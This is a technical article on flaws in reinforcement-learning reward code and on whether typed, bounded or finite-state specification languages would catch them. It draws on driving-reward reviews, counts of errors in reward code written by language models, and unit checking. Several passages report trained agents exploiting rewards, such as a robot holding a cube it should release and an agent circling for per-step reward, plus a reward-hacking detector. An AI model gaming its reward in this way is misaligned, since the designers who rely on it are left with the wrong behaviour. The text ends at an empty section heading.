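# Which Recurring Flaws in Reinforcement Learning Reward Code a Restricted Specification Language Would Have Prevented

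## Reward functions as programs, and the languages proposed to restrict them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and a reward function supplied by the designer returns a number, the reward. Over thousands or millions of steps, training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers train walking robots, robot arms and game-playing programs this way.

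Researchers usually model the situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action, and nothing earlier matters. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, a probability for each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

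$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps from now has about 37% of the weight of the same reward received now.

Training usually runs in episodes. In each one, the environment resets to a starting state and the agent acts until the episode stops. Some episodes stop in a terminal state, which the task defines as ending the episode, such as a fall or a completed delivery. Others stop only because they reach a time limit. This difference affects the learning algorithm. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate $q(s, a)$ of the expected return from each action in each state. After an ordinary step, it moves that estimate toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a')$, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. After a step into a terminal state, it moves the estimate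 toward $r$ alone, because no further reward follows.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the reward that defines the task from the reward that lays "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn it. The first is the true reward, meant to measure how well the agent did, and the second is shaping. A robot that must reach a door might earn 10 for reaching it (true reward) and a little for each metre it moves closer (shaping). Most reward code adds the two together without marking which terms are which.

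### Why ordinary code resists analysis

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that users program the reward function themselves in most applications, yet learning methods treat it as a black box that takes in a transition and returns a number. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, make the same criticism and add that a black box gives no information about why the agent received a reward. Both groups want to expose the function's structure to the agent so that it could learn faster. That structure would be just as useful to a person looking for mistakes before training.

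Reward functions are usually written in Python, which places almost no restrictions on what they can do. A function can call the simulator, keep hidden counters between steps, loop, or divide by a quantity that is sometimes zero. A designer can test it on sample states, but the sample may miss a state where it fails. It would be better to have a program that reads the code and proves that the reward can never exceed some limit.

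No such program can work for all code. This follows from a result Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property. Such a question is called undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time.

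A small reward function shows where the difficulty comes from. Let `P` be any program and `n` the number of steps the agent has taken in a task without a time limit.

```python
def reward(n):
    if stops_within(P, n):   # run P for n steps and see
        return n
    return 0
```

This function always finishes. Its reward is always 0 if `P` runs forever, but grows without limit as `n` increases if `P` ever stops. A checker that could decide boundedness for every Python reward could therefore solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether an arbitrary program stops.

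Nobody writes rewards like this one, and the theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds because it concerns all programs at once. A particular reward function with a dozen arithmetic operations and no loops is often easy to check. A checker for full Python can also be perfectly reliable whenever it gives an answer, provided it may sometimes return "don't know" or raise a false alarm. The larger obstacle for real reward code is probably that the function reads `obs[7]` or calls a simulator routine, and the checker has no information about what unit the number has or how large it can get.

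Some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward function. Abel and colleagues studied this limit in finite environments with known transition probabilities. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that determines whether a Markov reward function captures the task and returns one if it exists. In one example where none exists, the agent has two states and two actions, hence four policies, and the designer accepts three of them. Any Markov reward that makes those three exactly optimal makes the fourth optimal too. A designer can still find a reward if the three acceptable policies only need to beat the fourth and don't have to tie with each other. Markov rewards written in Python have the same limit, so a designer who gives up Python for a language of Markov rewards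 loses nothing in this respect.

### Typing

A restricted specification language is a language for writing rewards or tasks that omits much of what a general-purpose language allows, so that a program can check properties of the specification before training. These checks are static, meaning that they examine the text without running it. The proposals differ in what they omit, but their restrictions are of three kinds, which a designer can adopt separately: typing, boundedness and decidable structure.

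In a typed language every quantity comes with a declaration of what kind of thing it is, and the checker refuses expressions that combine kinds wrongly. Ordinary programming types separate numbers from text, which is too coarse for rewards, where almost everything is a number. Useful reward types record the physical dimension and unit, whether a term is a gain or a cost, and where the value comes from. Here is a reward for lifting a cube, as a weighted sum of typed terms in an invented notation:

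```
input reach  : length [0 m, 2 m]  from camera    # gripper to cube
input height : length [0 m, 1 m]  from camera    # cube above table
input held   : flag   {0, 1}      from gripper

gain 1.0 * (1 - reach / 2 m)
gain 2.0 * (height / 1 m)
gain 5.0 * held
```

Dividing a length by a length gives a plain number, so each line is a plain number and the lines can be added. If the designer forgets the division and writes `1 - reach`, the checker rejects the line because it subtracts a length from a plain number. The check takes one pass through the text and can locate the incorrect term.

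This is less convenient than working with raw data, because the designer can no longer read values from an observation vector by index and must declare every input, including its source. The protection is also limited, because the checker compares the formulas only with the declarations, not with the robot. If a camera driver delivers centimetres where the designer declared metres, the checker will not detect the error.

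Requiring reward code to be a weighted sum probably takes away little freedom. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which a language model writes and revises reward code, reports that most of the Python rewards were weighted sums and that later revisions mainly tuned the coefficients. The paper says this to explain why further revisions gained little, and it publishes no count to support it. One model wrote every reward, all for simulated robots and similar control tasks. Language to Rewards, an older system included in the benchmark, is already more restricted, since its language model writes code that only sets the weights of predefined terms. A weighted sum can still contain any code within a term, so most of the checking depends on what the language allows there.

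### Boundedness

A bounded term is one whose value provably stays within a stated finite range. The checker starts from the declared ranges of the inputs and works upward through the formula, one operation at a time. In the cube example, `reach / 2 m` lies between 0 and 1, so the first line does too. The second lies between 0 and 2 and the third between 0 and 5, which puts the whole reward between 0 and 8 on every step. A bound on the reward gives a bound on the return. If the reward never exceeds $B$ in size and $\gamma$ is below 1, the return never exceeds

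$$B + \gamma B + \gamma^2 B + \dots = \frac{B}{1 - \gamma},$$

which for the cube reward at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 800.

To get this, the designer gives up any operation whose result could be unbounded. Division is allowed only where the divisor's range is bounded away from zero, and the same restriction applies to the argument of a logarithm. An input without a declared range may appear only inside a function that clips it. Because the calculation treats the inputs as varying independently, it may report a wider range than the reward ever takes. The checker therefore sometimes rejects a harmless formula, which the designer then has to rewrite.

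Some languages build the bound into the grammar. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, specify rewards in a version of linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states that has operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". In the ordinary logic a statement is true or false. In theirs it has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The basic statements get their degrees from a labelling function, the code that turns raw states into the named events or facts that the formal specification uses. After that:

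- "not $\varphi$" has the value 1 minus the value of $\varphi$;
- "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" has the smaller of the two values;
- "eventually $\varphi$" takes the largest value of $\varphi$ along the sequence, and "always $\varphi$" the smallest.

Each of these operations keeps values between 0 and 1, so a formula of any length does too. The designer gives each formula a weight, and the reward from it lies between zero and that weight, except that violating a safety formula brings a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode. The formulas therefore need no range check, but the labelling function, which is ordinary code, still has to map distances, speeds and forces into the range from 0 to 1.

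### Decidable structure

The third restriction limits what information about the past a reward can depend on and the order in which events can earn it. If this memory is a finite set of states, the specification is a finite graph, and a program can answer many questions about it by searching that graph. For example, the program can check whether any path leads to the final reward or whether two specifications accept the same histories.

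A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events and pays a reward on each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations:

```
start in u0

u0: coffee and not decoration  -> u1,   pay 0
u0: decoration                 -> end,  pay 0
u1: office and not decoration  -> end,  pay 1
u1: decoration                 -> end,  pay 0
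otherwise stay,                         pay 0
```

State `u0` means that the robot has no coffee yet, `u1` means that it has some, and `end` is terminal. At every step, a labelling function determines which of the events `coffee`, `office` and `decoration` hold in the environment. The machine then changes state and outputs a reward. Because the machine's state records whether the robot has coffee, arriving at the office earns 1 after collecting coffee and 0 before. A reward based on location alone could not make this distinction. The agent observes the machine's state along with the environment's, so the combination is again a Markov decision process and standard learning algorithms apply.

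A finite reward machine can count to five with five states, but it cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that no reward machine can express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached some state, because the machine can distinguish histories only by regular expressions over what happened. Donnelly and colleagues lift this limit by borrowing a monitoring language with variables. Their specifications can require, for example, that a robot that moved north by some distance $y$ must next move south by the same $y$. The resulting machine may have infinitely many states, so a search of its graph may never finish, and checks that depend on that search are no longer guaranteed to produce an answer.

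The general form of the reward machine also has a loophole. The example uses a *simple* reward machine, which outputs plain numbers. In the general version, each state holds a whole reward function over environment states and actions, which the machine applies while it is in that state. Any Markov reward therefore fits into a machine with a single state. A designer could paste an entire existing Python reward into that state and technically have a reward machine, but the code would be no easier to check.

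A designer may prefer not to draw machines at all. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, proposed SPECTRL, a small language derived from temporal logic, and a compiler that produces the machine and the reward. A specification in SPECTRL has one of four forms:

```
achieve b            reach a state where b holds
task ensuring b      do the task, with b true throughout
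task1 ; task2        do the first task, then the second
task1 or task2       do either one
```

Here `b` combines basic conditions with "and" and "or". The authors' running example sends a robot to a point $q$ and then a point $p$, around an obstacle $O$ and without running out of fuel:

```
achieve (reach q ; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)
```

The compiler turns this into a task monitor with four states and four registers, which are variables that hold real numbers. Two registers record how close the robot was to $q$ and to $p$ when it completed those subtasks. The other two track the smallest distance to the obstacle and the lowest fuel level so far. The reward for a completed run is the smallest of the four numbers, and it is positive when the run satisfies the specification. Incomplete runs get partial credit, which never reverses the order of two runs with different unshaped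 rewards.

SPECTRL's monitors contain no cycles except for waiting in place, so the language cannot directly express a task such as "keep patrolling". It also has no numerical weights, so a designer cannot state that saving fuel matters half as much as arriving early. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that every task whose success depends only on the first $H$ steps, for some fixed $H$, has an equivalent SPECTRL specification. But the proof spells out accepted histories letter by letter, and the resulting specification could be far too long for anyone to write or read.

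SPECTRL also imposes one restriction, finite structure, without the other two. Its example reward takes the minimum of a distance and a fuel level, a comparison that a language with units would not allow. Its unshaped reward is minus infinity for any run that does not reach a final state, and the partial credit that replaces it relies on two numerical bounds that Jothimurugan and colleagues assume are given. The basic conditions may be arbitrary functions of the state, so the checker does not cover the code inside `reach` or `avoid`, and Rice's theorem applies in full to that code.

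The published evidence for these languages concerns how well agents learn. On seven navigation tasks with a simulated point robot, SPECTRL came close to a 100% success rate in every run on five tasks and in four of five runs on the other two. Both rival methods did poorly on the tasks that needed memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured sample efficiency and the quality of the learned policies, and Adalat and Belardinelli measured speed of convergence and task completion. These results don't show whether designers make fewer mistakes with such a language than with Python.

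### A running example: driving to a charging dock

An invented reward function makes it possible to try each restriction on the same code. A small wheeled robot must drive to its charging dock. A time step lasts 0.1 seconds, the discount factor is 0.99, and a time limit cuts the episode off after 200 steps. The action is a pair of motor commands `u`, each between −1 and 1. The designer has written this:

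```python
def reward(d, d_new, theta, u, c, sim, collided):
    r = 2.0 * max(0.0, d - d_new)        # progress
    r += -0.1 * abs(theta)               # heading
    r += 0.1 * (u[0]**2 + u[1]**2)       # effort
    r += -0.01 / c                       # clearance
    r += -0.5 * sim.wheel_slip           # slip
    r += -0.1                            # time
    if collided:
        r += -5.0                        # collision
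    if d_new < 0.05:
        r += 10.0                        # docking
    return r
```

| Term | What it reads | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| progress | $d$ and $d'$, the distance to the dock in metres before and after the step (`d_new` in the code) | movement toward the dock |
| heading | $\theta$, the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the dock; the designer meant radians, but the calling code supplies degrees | a robot that faces the dock |
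| effort | $u$, the two motor commands | a charge for hard driving; the plus sign should be a minus |
| clearance | $c$, the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle | a wide berth around obstacles |
| slip | $s$, the wheel slip, read directly from the simulator | no skidding |
| time | nothing | quick docking |
| collision | a flag for contact with an obstacle | no crashes |
| docking | $d'$ | arrival within 5 centimetres of the dock |

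The docking and collision terms belong to the true reward. The progress and heading terms are shaping rewards, meant to guide the robot before it has learned to reach the dock.

With these settings, a full episode lasts 20 seconds, and a reward on the last step carries about 13.5% of the weight of one on the first. A reward of 1 on every step of a full episode gives a discounted return of about 86.6. The reward function returns only a number. Separate code in the environment ends the episode when the robot hits something or reaches the time limit. A reader can't tell from the reward function whether docking also ends the episode.

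## What reviews of published reward functions found, and how to judge prevention

The flaws in the docking reward are invented. The most detailed record of real ones is a review by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which covers 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The reviewers took every such paper they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and added some from respected venues specialising in driving. They then picked ten "focus papers", arbitrarily by their own account, and reconstructed each one's reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Only one of the ten papers stated all four, so for the other nine the reviewers had to write to the authors.

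### Eight checks on driving rewards

The review applies eight sanity checks to these rewards. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | rewards for how the car drives, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| 2. Preference order | two drives that people rank one way and the return ranks the other way |
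| 3. Risk tolerance | a break-even accident rate that people would not accept |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | bad behaviour that recurs after training because the reward pays for it |
| 5. Missing attributes | outcomes that matter but earn or cost nothing |
| 6. Redundant attributes | one outcome that two terms both count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | a reward that the designer tuned until the trained agent behaved well |
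| 8. Incomplete description | an unstated reward term, discount factor, time step or ending rule |

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. Two more arguably did, and four did not. The shaping terms reward a car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and penalise it for leaving the centre of the lane or for steering away from straight ahead. One reward function penalises every lane change, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

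Eight of the 13 were focus papers, and none of these separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping could change which policy is best. Only two acknowledged using shaping. Only three reported the return their trained cars achieved, and most compared policies by some other measure. This makes a bad result hard to interpret. If a trained car keeps crashing, the learning algorithm may have failed, or it may have succeeded at maximising a reward that makes crashing worthwhile.

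One team traced a fault to its own reward shaping. In a racing video game, its cars missed the best line through the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre. The review mentions no other loophole that a car learned to exploit, and none that was catastrophic. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed the catastrophic ones. All eight teams that described their design process said they had started from a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues later studied this practice among expert designers.

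The review gives examples of missing and redundant attributes but no counts. A reward for progress that omits passenger comfort permits harsh acceleration. A reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

For the second check, the reviewers compared two drives that almost anyone would rank the same way: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking place. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten focus papers, since collisions were impossible in the tenth. They summed the rewards without discounting, which they consider the right way to specify a task with episodes, although nearly all the papers discounted during training.

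Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of them comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It charges 0.00002 times the collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2 each for driving fully onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. On a route of 1 km, a car that reaches 60 km/h and then wrecks itself in the opposite lane at the halfway point earns

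$$500 + 3 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501,$$

while the parked car earns 0. Discounting would not reverse the order here, because the parked car earns nothing at any step and the moving car collects payments throughout the drive before a small charge at the end. A weight of 0.00002 looks as if someone chose it for damage measured in much larger numbers, but the review does not settle that.

These calculations depend on guesses about speed and route length. The guesses probably don't matter much, since the crash scores more than 500 points higher in all seven cases and none of the seven collision penalties exceeds 100. The rewards for speed or distance at every step add up to more than the single collision penalty. One of the seven is the racing game, where it is reasonable to prefer driving to parking.

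The two remaining rewards rank the crash below the parked car, so the third check asks how much risk of a crash they tolerate. Suppose that each trip either succeeds, with probability $p$, or ends in a crash halfway. At some value of $p$ the expected return from driving equals the return from staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Knox and colleagues call this value the indifference point. If the car succeeds more often than that, the reward favours driving.

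One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. The reviewers assumed that a successful crossing covers about 20 metres in 4 seconds, and that a car that never moves stays still until the 20-second time limit.

- The successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.
- The crash comes after 10 steps and returns $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$.
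- The parked car waits 100 steps and returns $-1$.

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835.$$

A car that crashes on about one crossing in six therefore does as well as one that never moves. For each crash, the car completes $0.835/0.165 \approx 5.06$ crossings plus half of the one that ends in the crash, so the break-even rate is $5.56 \times 0.02 = 0.11$ km per collision.

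The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at 1.02 km per collision. It is the strictest of the nine, yet a driver could break even under it while crashing 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimate a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States does. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the accident rate of drivers that age by a published risk factor for alcohol, and it averages over all kinds of road, whereas a left turn across traffic is more dangerous per kilometre than most driving. Even if it were off by a factor of a hundred, all nine rewards would still break even at a higher crash rate than the teenager's.

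The LeTS-Drive calculation also contains an error. The review's appendix gives the return for the crash as −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The stated reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the published $p$ of 0.9617. The final answer is right, but a program that computed returns from a declared reward would not have printed the wrong intermediate number.

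Designers have a practical reason for setting such low penalties. To reach 2,000 km per collision, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, against a reward of 1 for success. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty of that size it would quickly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives tolerably or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The second method is a form of shaping that ends before training does. It also requires the designer to write down the true value, which none of the eight shaped focus papers did.

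The review shows that serious flaws repeatedly passed peer review, but not how common they are elsewhere, because its ten focus papers come from one field and were not a random sample. Knox and colleagues say the same flaws seem common in other applications, but they call that impression anecdotal.

### Errors in reward code written by language models

Knox and colleagues worked from formulas and descriptions, which can't contain a misspelled variable or an index that points to the wrong sensor. Most evidence about such coding errors comes from systems in which a language model writes the reward code, because they produce hundreds of functions and make errors easy to count.

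In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write ten reward functions for each of ten robot-manipulation tasks and reviewed all 100 by hand. Six misused an attribute from a different class of object, three referred to a nonexistent attribute, three had a syntax error or combined arrays of incompatible shapes, and one imported a function from the wrong package. The other 87 ran. When the prompt included one expert-written example from another task, the error counts, in the same order, were four, two, three and one, and 90 functions ran. Returning the error messages to the model for another attempt reduced the failure rate from about 10% to nearly zero.

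In that breakdown, "correct" means only that the code ran without an error. One of the system's rewards for stacking two cubes ran well enough to train a robot, which learned to place the first cube on the second but never let go of it. The model rewrote the reward only after a person watched the video and pointed this out.

*An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) gives a larger count, for a simulation in which trucks form convoys to save fuel. GPT-4o wrote 600 reward functions, of which 55 failed. Undefined or nonexistent variables caused 34 failures, syntax errors caused 15, and runtime errors, mainly division by zero, caused 6. When the model first had to answer questions about the simulator's code, only 4 of another 600 functions failed, all because of syntax errors.

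Counts from different papers are hard to combine because the papers categorize errors differently. The truck paper classes an undefined variable as a "semantic" error. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which generates rewards for Minecraft, uses the same term for a misunderstanding of the task. A checker can easily find an undefined variable but may be unable to find a misunderstanding of the task.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) measured how often reward code from four systems failed to execute. Language to Rewards, which lets the model choose only the reward weights, had the lowest failure rate. Text2Reward, where the model writes free-form Python, had the highest, often because of undefined variables or code that did not follow the required template. This is indirect evidence that restricted languages prevent such failures, because the systems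 also differ in other ways. But the explanation is plausible, since a model that only chooses numbers has few opportunities to use an undefined variable.

The restriction also limited which rewards could be written. Xie and colleagues could apply their version of Language to Rewards to only two of six manipulation tasks, because it represents each object by a single point and cannot describe the surface of a chair. In a separate test, they deleted the `if` statements from expert-written rewards for all six tasks, leaving plain sums of terms. These rewards worked about as well as the generated ones on three easier tasks but failed on the three harder ones, which needed different rewards at different stages. A language of weighted sums would therefore need some way to express stages, such as the states of a reward machine.

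The newest breakdown covers reward code that runs but trains agents badly. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They found two recurring failures. One is "reward flooding", in which the rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One such function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The other recurring failure is a misunderstanding of the interface, such as using the wrong number for an action. Shaping that is too weak to help was rarer. Wang and colleagues describe this as a qualitative audit and give no frequencies.

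Interface errors also depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt described every action and every available field, all the reward functions from three models passed an automated check of syntax and interface use, on two tasks with ten runs each. Restricted languages may therefore be becoming less useful for catching undefined variables, at least when a recent model writes the code from complete documentation. Passing the check does not rule out reward flooding, because a function can use every field correctly and still reward an agent for walking in circles.

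### What each kind of review can reveal

| Material examined | Example | Flaws it can reveal | Flaws it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, units and episode rules | Knox and colleagues | mixed shaping, bad trade-offs, missing or double-counted outcomes | differences between the formula and the code |
| Code, executed but not used for training | Xie and colleagues | undefined names, mismatched shapes, division by zero | code that runs and rewards the wrong behaviour |
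| Code and the behaviour it trained | Wang and colleagues | repeated payments, misread actions | bad trade-offs in situations that training rarely reached |

The docking reward contains flaws from more than one row. A published formula would show the plus sign on its effort term but not the mismatch between degrees and radians, because the formula would contain only $\theta$ and the error lies in the calling code. Knox and colleagues collected units from authors and learned, for instance, that one focus paper measured heading in degrees and speed in km/h, but they could not confirm that the code did the same. They also rarely learned whether the learning algorithm treated a time limit as a terminal state when it made its updates, which even a complete reward formula does not show.

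Watching the trained agent for signs of a flawed reward may also produce false alarms. Wang and colleagues had a program flag possible reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded. In small reruns with three random seeds, removing this check raised success on one task from 71% to 100%. The researchers suspect the check had been triggering repairs to rewards that already worked.

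### When a restriction counts as prevention

The claim that a language "would have prevented" a flaw is counterfactual, but software researchers have tested similar claims by going back to old bugs. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) did this for JavaScript, where programmers don't declare the types of their variables. Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript each extend JavaScript with type annotations and a checker that enforces them. The researchers sampled 400 fixed bugs from 398 public projects, retrieved the code as it stood just before each fix, added type annotations around the lines the fix had changed, and ran both checkers.

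Their example is a function meant to add two numbers. If a programmer passes it the number 3 and the text "0", JavaScript joins them and returns "30". If an annotation declares both inputs to be numbers, either checker rejects the call.

Each checker detected 60 of the 400 bugs (15%, 95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%), and together they detected 63. Of the bugs that neither could detect, 78% were errors in implementing the specification, where the program's types were consistent but it did the wrong thing.

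Gao and colleagues allowed only annotations that would also be right in a fully annotated, correct version of the program. The study depends on this rule because an annotator who knows about a bug could otherwise "detect" it by declaring something false, for instance that the sum of two numbers is a true-or-false value, and the checker would then report errors in correct code too.

The same approach works for rewards. It needs the flawed reward, a corrected version, and a language whose rules are settled before anyone looks at the flaw. The assessor translates the flawed reward into the language as directly as possible and runs the checker with only the declarations the language requires. If the reward passes, the assessor may add one true fact about the task and run the checker again. The corrected reward has to pass with the same declarations. There are four possible verdicts.

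- **Unwritable:** the language cannot express the flaw. Where a designer only sets the weights of predefined terms, a call to a nonexistent function is unwritable.
- **Rejected:** the checker refuses the reward with no help beyond the required declarations. In the typed notation for lifting a cube, a term that reads `hight` is rejected because no declared input has that name.
- **Caught if declared:** the checker refuses the reward only if the designer states an extra fact. The CARLA reward could pass a check of names and ranges. If the language could compare the returns of two described drives, a designer who declared that a crash after 500 metres must earn less than parking would get a refusal, because 501 is more than 0.
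- **Undetected:** the reward passes. If a robot should release a cube and the reward pays it for holding on, the names, units and ranges can all be in order.

A language counts as preventing a flaw only if it also accepts the corrected reward. Without this requirement, a language that rejected every reward would count as preventing every flaw. Likewise, a language of plain weighted sums doesn't count as preventing a flaw in a staged reward if it also rejects the staged reward that works.

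A flaw can also move from the specification to another part of the system. If a language forbids division, for example, the designer might compute the same quotient in the labelling function, and the fault would remain. Such a case counts as undetected unless the restriction also covers the labelling function.

Verdicts also depend on the checker and its version. While Gao and colleagues were working, Microsoft released TypeScript 2.0, which added a strict check for missing values. It detected 22 bugs in their sample that version 1.8 had missed, raising the number detected by 58%. A modest addition to a reward language's rules can likewise change a verdict from "undetected" to "rejected".

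No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on reward code. Judgments about whether a restricted language would have prevented a reward flaw therefore rest on reasoning about each case, and counting them would not give a catch rate comparable to the 15% for JavaScript.

### Biases from trial and error and from hindsight

Reviews of published reward functions miss the flaws that designers fixed before publication. A designer who sees a simulated car driving in circles will change the reward before submitting the paper, so a reviewer never sees the version that a checker might have rejected in seconds. Gao and colleagues make the same point about the bugs they studied, which had already survived whatever testing and review the projects did. They consider 15% an underestimate of what type checking would catch during private development. In the language-model studies, about one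 function in ten failed outright. This gives a rough idea of what drafts look like before anyone runs them, though human programmers may make different mistakes.

Trial and error can also hide a flaw without removing it. In the docking reward, the heading term subtracts 9 points per step when the robot faces 90 degrees away from the dock, enough to overwhelm the other routine terms. A designer who notices that the robot does little but turn might cut the weight from 0.1 to about 0.002 and find that the reward works. That change roughly cancels the factor of 57 between radians and degrees. The published reward would then have a small weight and no visible error until someone reused it with an angle in radians.

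The flaws most likely to remain in published reward functions are those that cause no obvious problem in training. A simulated crash only triggers a reset, so a collision penalty that is thousands of times too small can look satisfactory. Such flaws concern what the designer wants and how much, and type and range checks help least with flaws of this kind. A restricted language will therefore probably look less useful against published rewards than it would have been while the designers were drafting them.

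Hindsight biases the result in the opposite direction, because Gao and colleagues had read each fix and knew where the bug was. On average, they needed 1.7 tokens of annotation and about four minutes to expose a bug with Flow, and 2.4 tokens and about five minutes with TypeScript. A programmer without that knowledge might have had to annotate the whole program. They reply that in a project that had always used a type checker, the rest of the code would already be annotated, and the change that introduced the bug would usually be small, with a median of 10 lines.

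For reward languages, that reply works only for declarations that every designer must make. If the language requires a unit for each input, the designer of the docking reward has to write one for the heading angle even if nothing seems wrong with it. An optional declaration, such as one that a crash must earn less than parking, helps only if the designer thinks to make it. That is easy after reading Knox and colleagues, but a designer who had thought of it in 2017 would probably have worked out the two returns and raised the penalty even without a checker. So "caught if declared" is much weaker evidence of prevention than "rejected".

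Deciding whether a tool would have prevented a bug takes judgement, even with written rules. Gao and colleagues had three people independently assess 80 of the bugs against each of the two checkers. All three agreed on 138 of the 160 decisions. Twelve of the other 22 were outright contradictions, and seven of those could have been avoided by settling two questions beforehand, including whether a misspelled library name counts as a type error. Assessors of reward languages face similar questions, such as whether a designer would have declared an angle in the unit the code actually supplies, and could reasonably disagree on some of them.

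## Types and units: catching unit errors and sign errors

A speed is a distance divided by a time, so a formula that adds a distance to a time cannot give a speed. Physicists find mistakes this way without knowing any of the values. A program can do the same for reward code once the designer declares a unit for each input. This check catches some errors reliably, but a reward's weights can hide others, and the check cannot detect a wrong sign.

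### Units as lists of exponents

A checker can store a unit as a list of exponents, one for each base unit. With the metre and the second as base units, in that order, a distance has the list (1, 0), a duration (0, 1), a speed (1, −1) and a plain number (0, 0). Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, in *Is it a Bug?*, a study of unit errors in robot software, give the two rules that cover most arithmetic:

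- Multiplication adds the lists, and division subtracts them. A speed times a duration is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0), which is a distance.
- Addition, subtraction, comparison and assignment require the same list on both sides.

In one program from their study, the developer computed a change in angle, `dth`, and a rate of turn, `vth`, but stored `dth` in the field for the rate. The change is in radians and the rate is in radians per second, so a checker rejects the assignment. On a heavy robot, this typo could cause a sudden sharp turn.

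The designer doesn't have to annotate every variable, because the checker can infer the missing units. Suppose that `d` and `d_new` are in metres, `dt` is in seconds, and the reward `r` must be a plain number:

```
v = (d - d_new) / dt
r = w * v
```

The difference has the list (1, 0), and dividing it by `dt` gives `v`, which has the list (1, −1). The weight `w` has no declared unit, so the checker assigns it the unknown list $(a, b)$. Their product has the list $(a + 1, b - 1)$, which must equal (0, 0). So $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, and the weight is in seconds per metre.

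Every unannotated variable adds a few unknown whole numbers, and every operation adds linear equations relating them. Known algorithms can always solve these equations or show that they have no solution, so unit inference is decidable. Andrew Kennedy worked out this method for a full programming language in the 1990s, and Microsoft's F# uses it.

The checker only looks for a consistent set of unit labels and doesn't predict what the program will compute, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. However, the checker rejects some programs that would run correctly. Canelas and colleagues found a robot program in which the same variable holds a forward speed in one branch and a turning speed in the other. The unit checker reported an error even though only one branch runs at a time and each is consistent. The language must also exclude powers such as `x**n` where `n` varies during the run, since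 the unit would vary with `n`.

Exponents alone don't distinguish centimetres from metres, because both are lengths. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a checker for drone software that adds one more number to each unit, the base-10 logarithm of its size. A centimetre is 10⁻² metres, so its number is −2. Logarithms turn the multiplication of sizes into addition, which keeps the equations linear. Without them, the checker would have to solve general polynomial equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can solve all of those. The extra number is needed to catch an error in ArduPilot, a widely used drone program, where a function subtracted metres from centimetres. As a result, the drone could fail to detect that it would pass too close to an obstacle.

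### Degrees and radians

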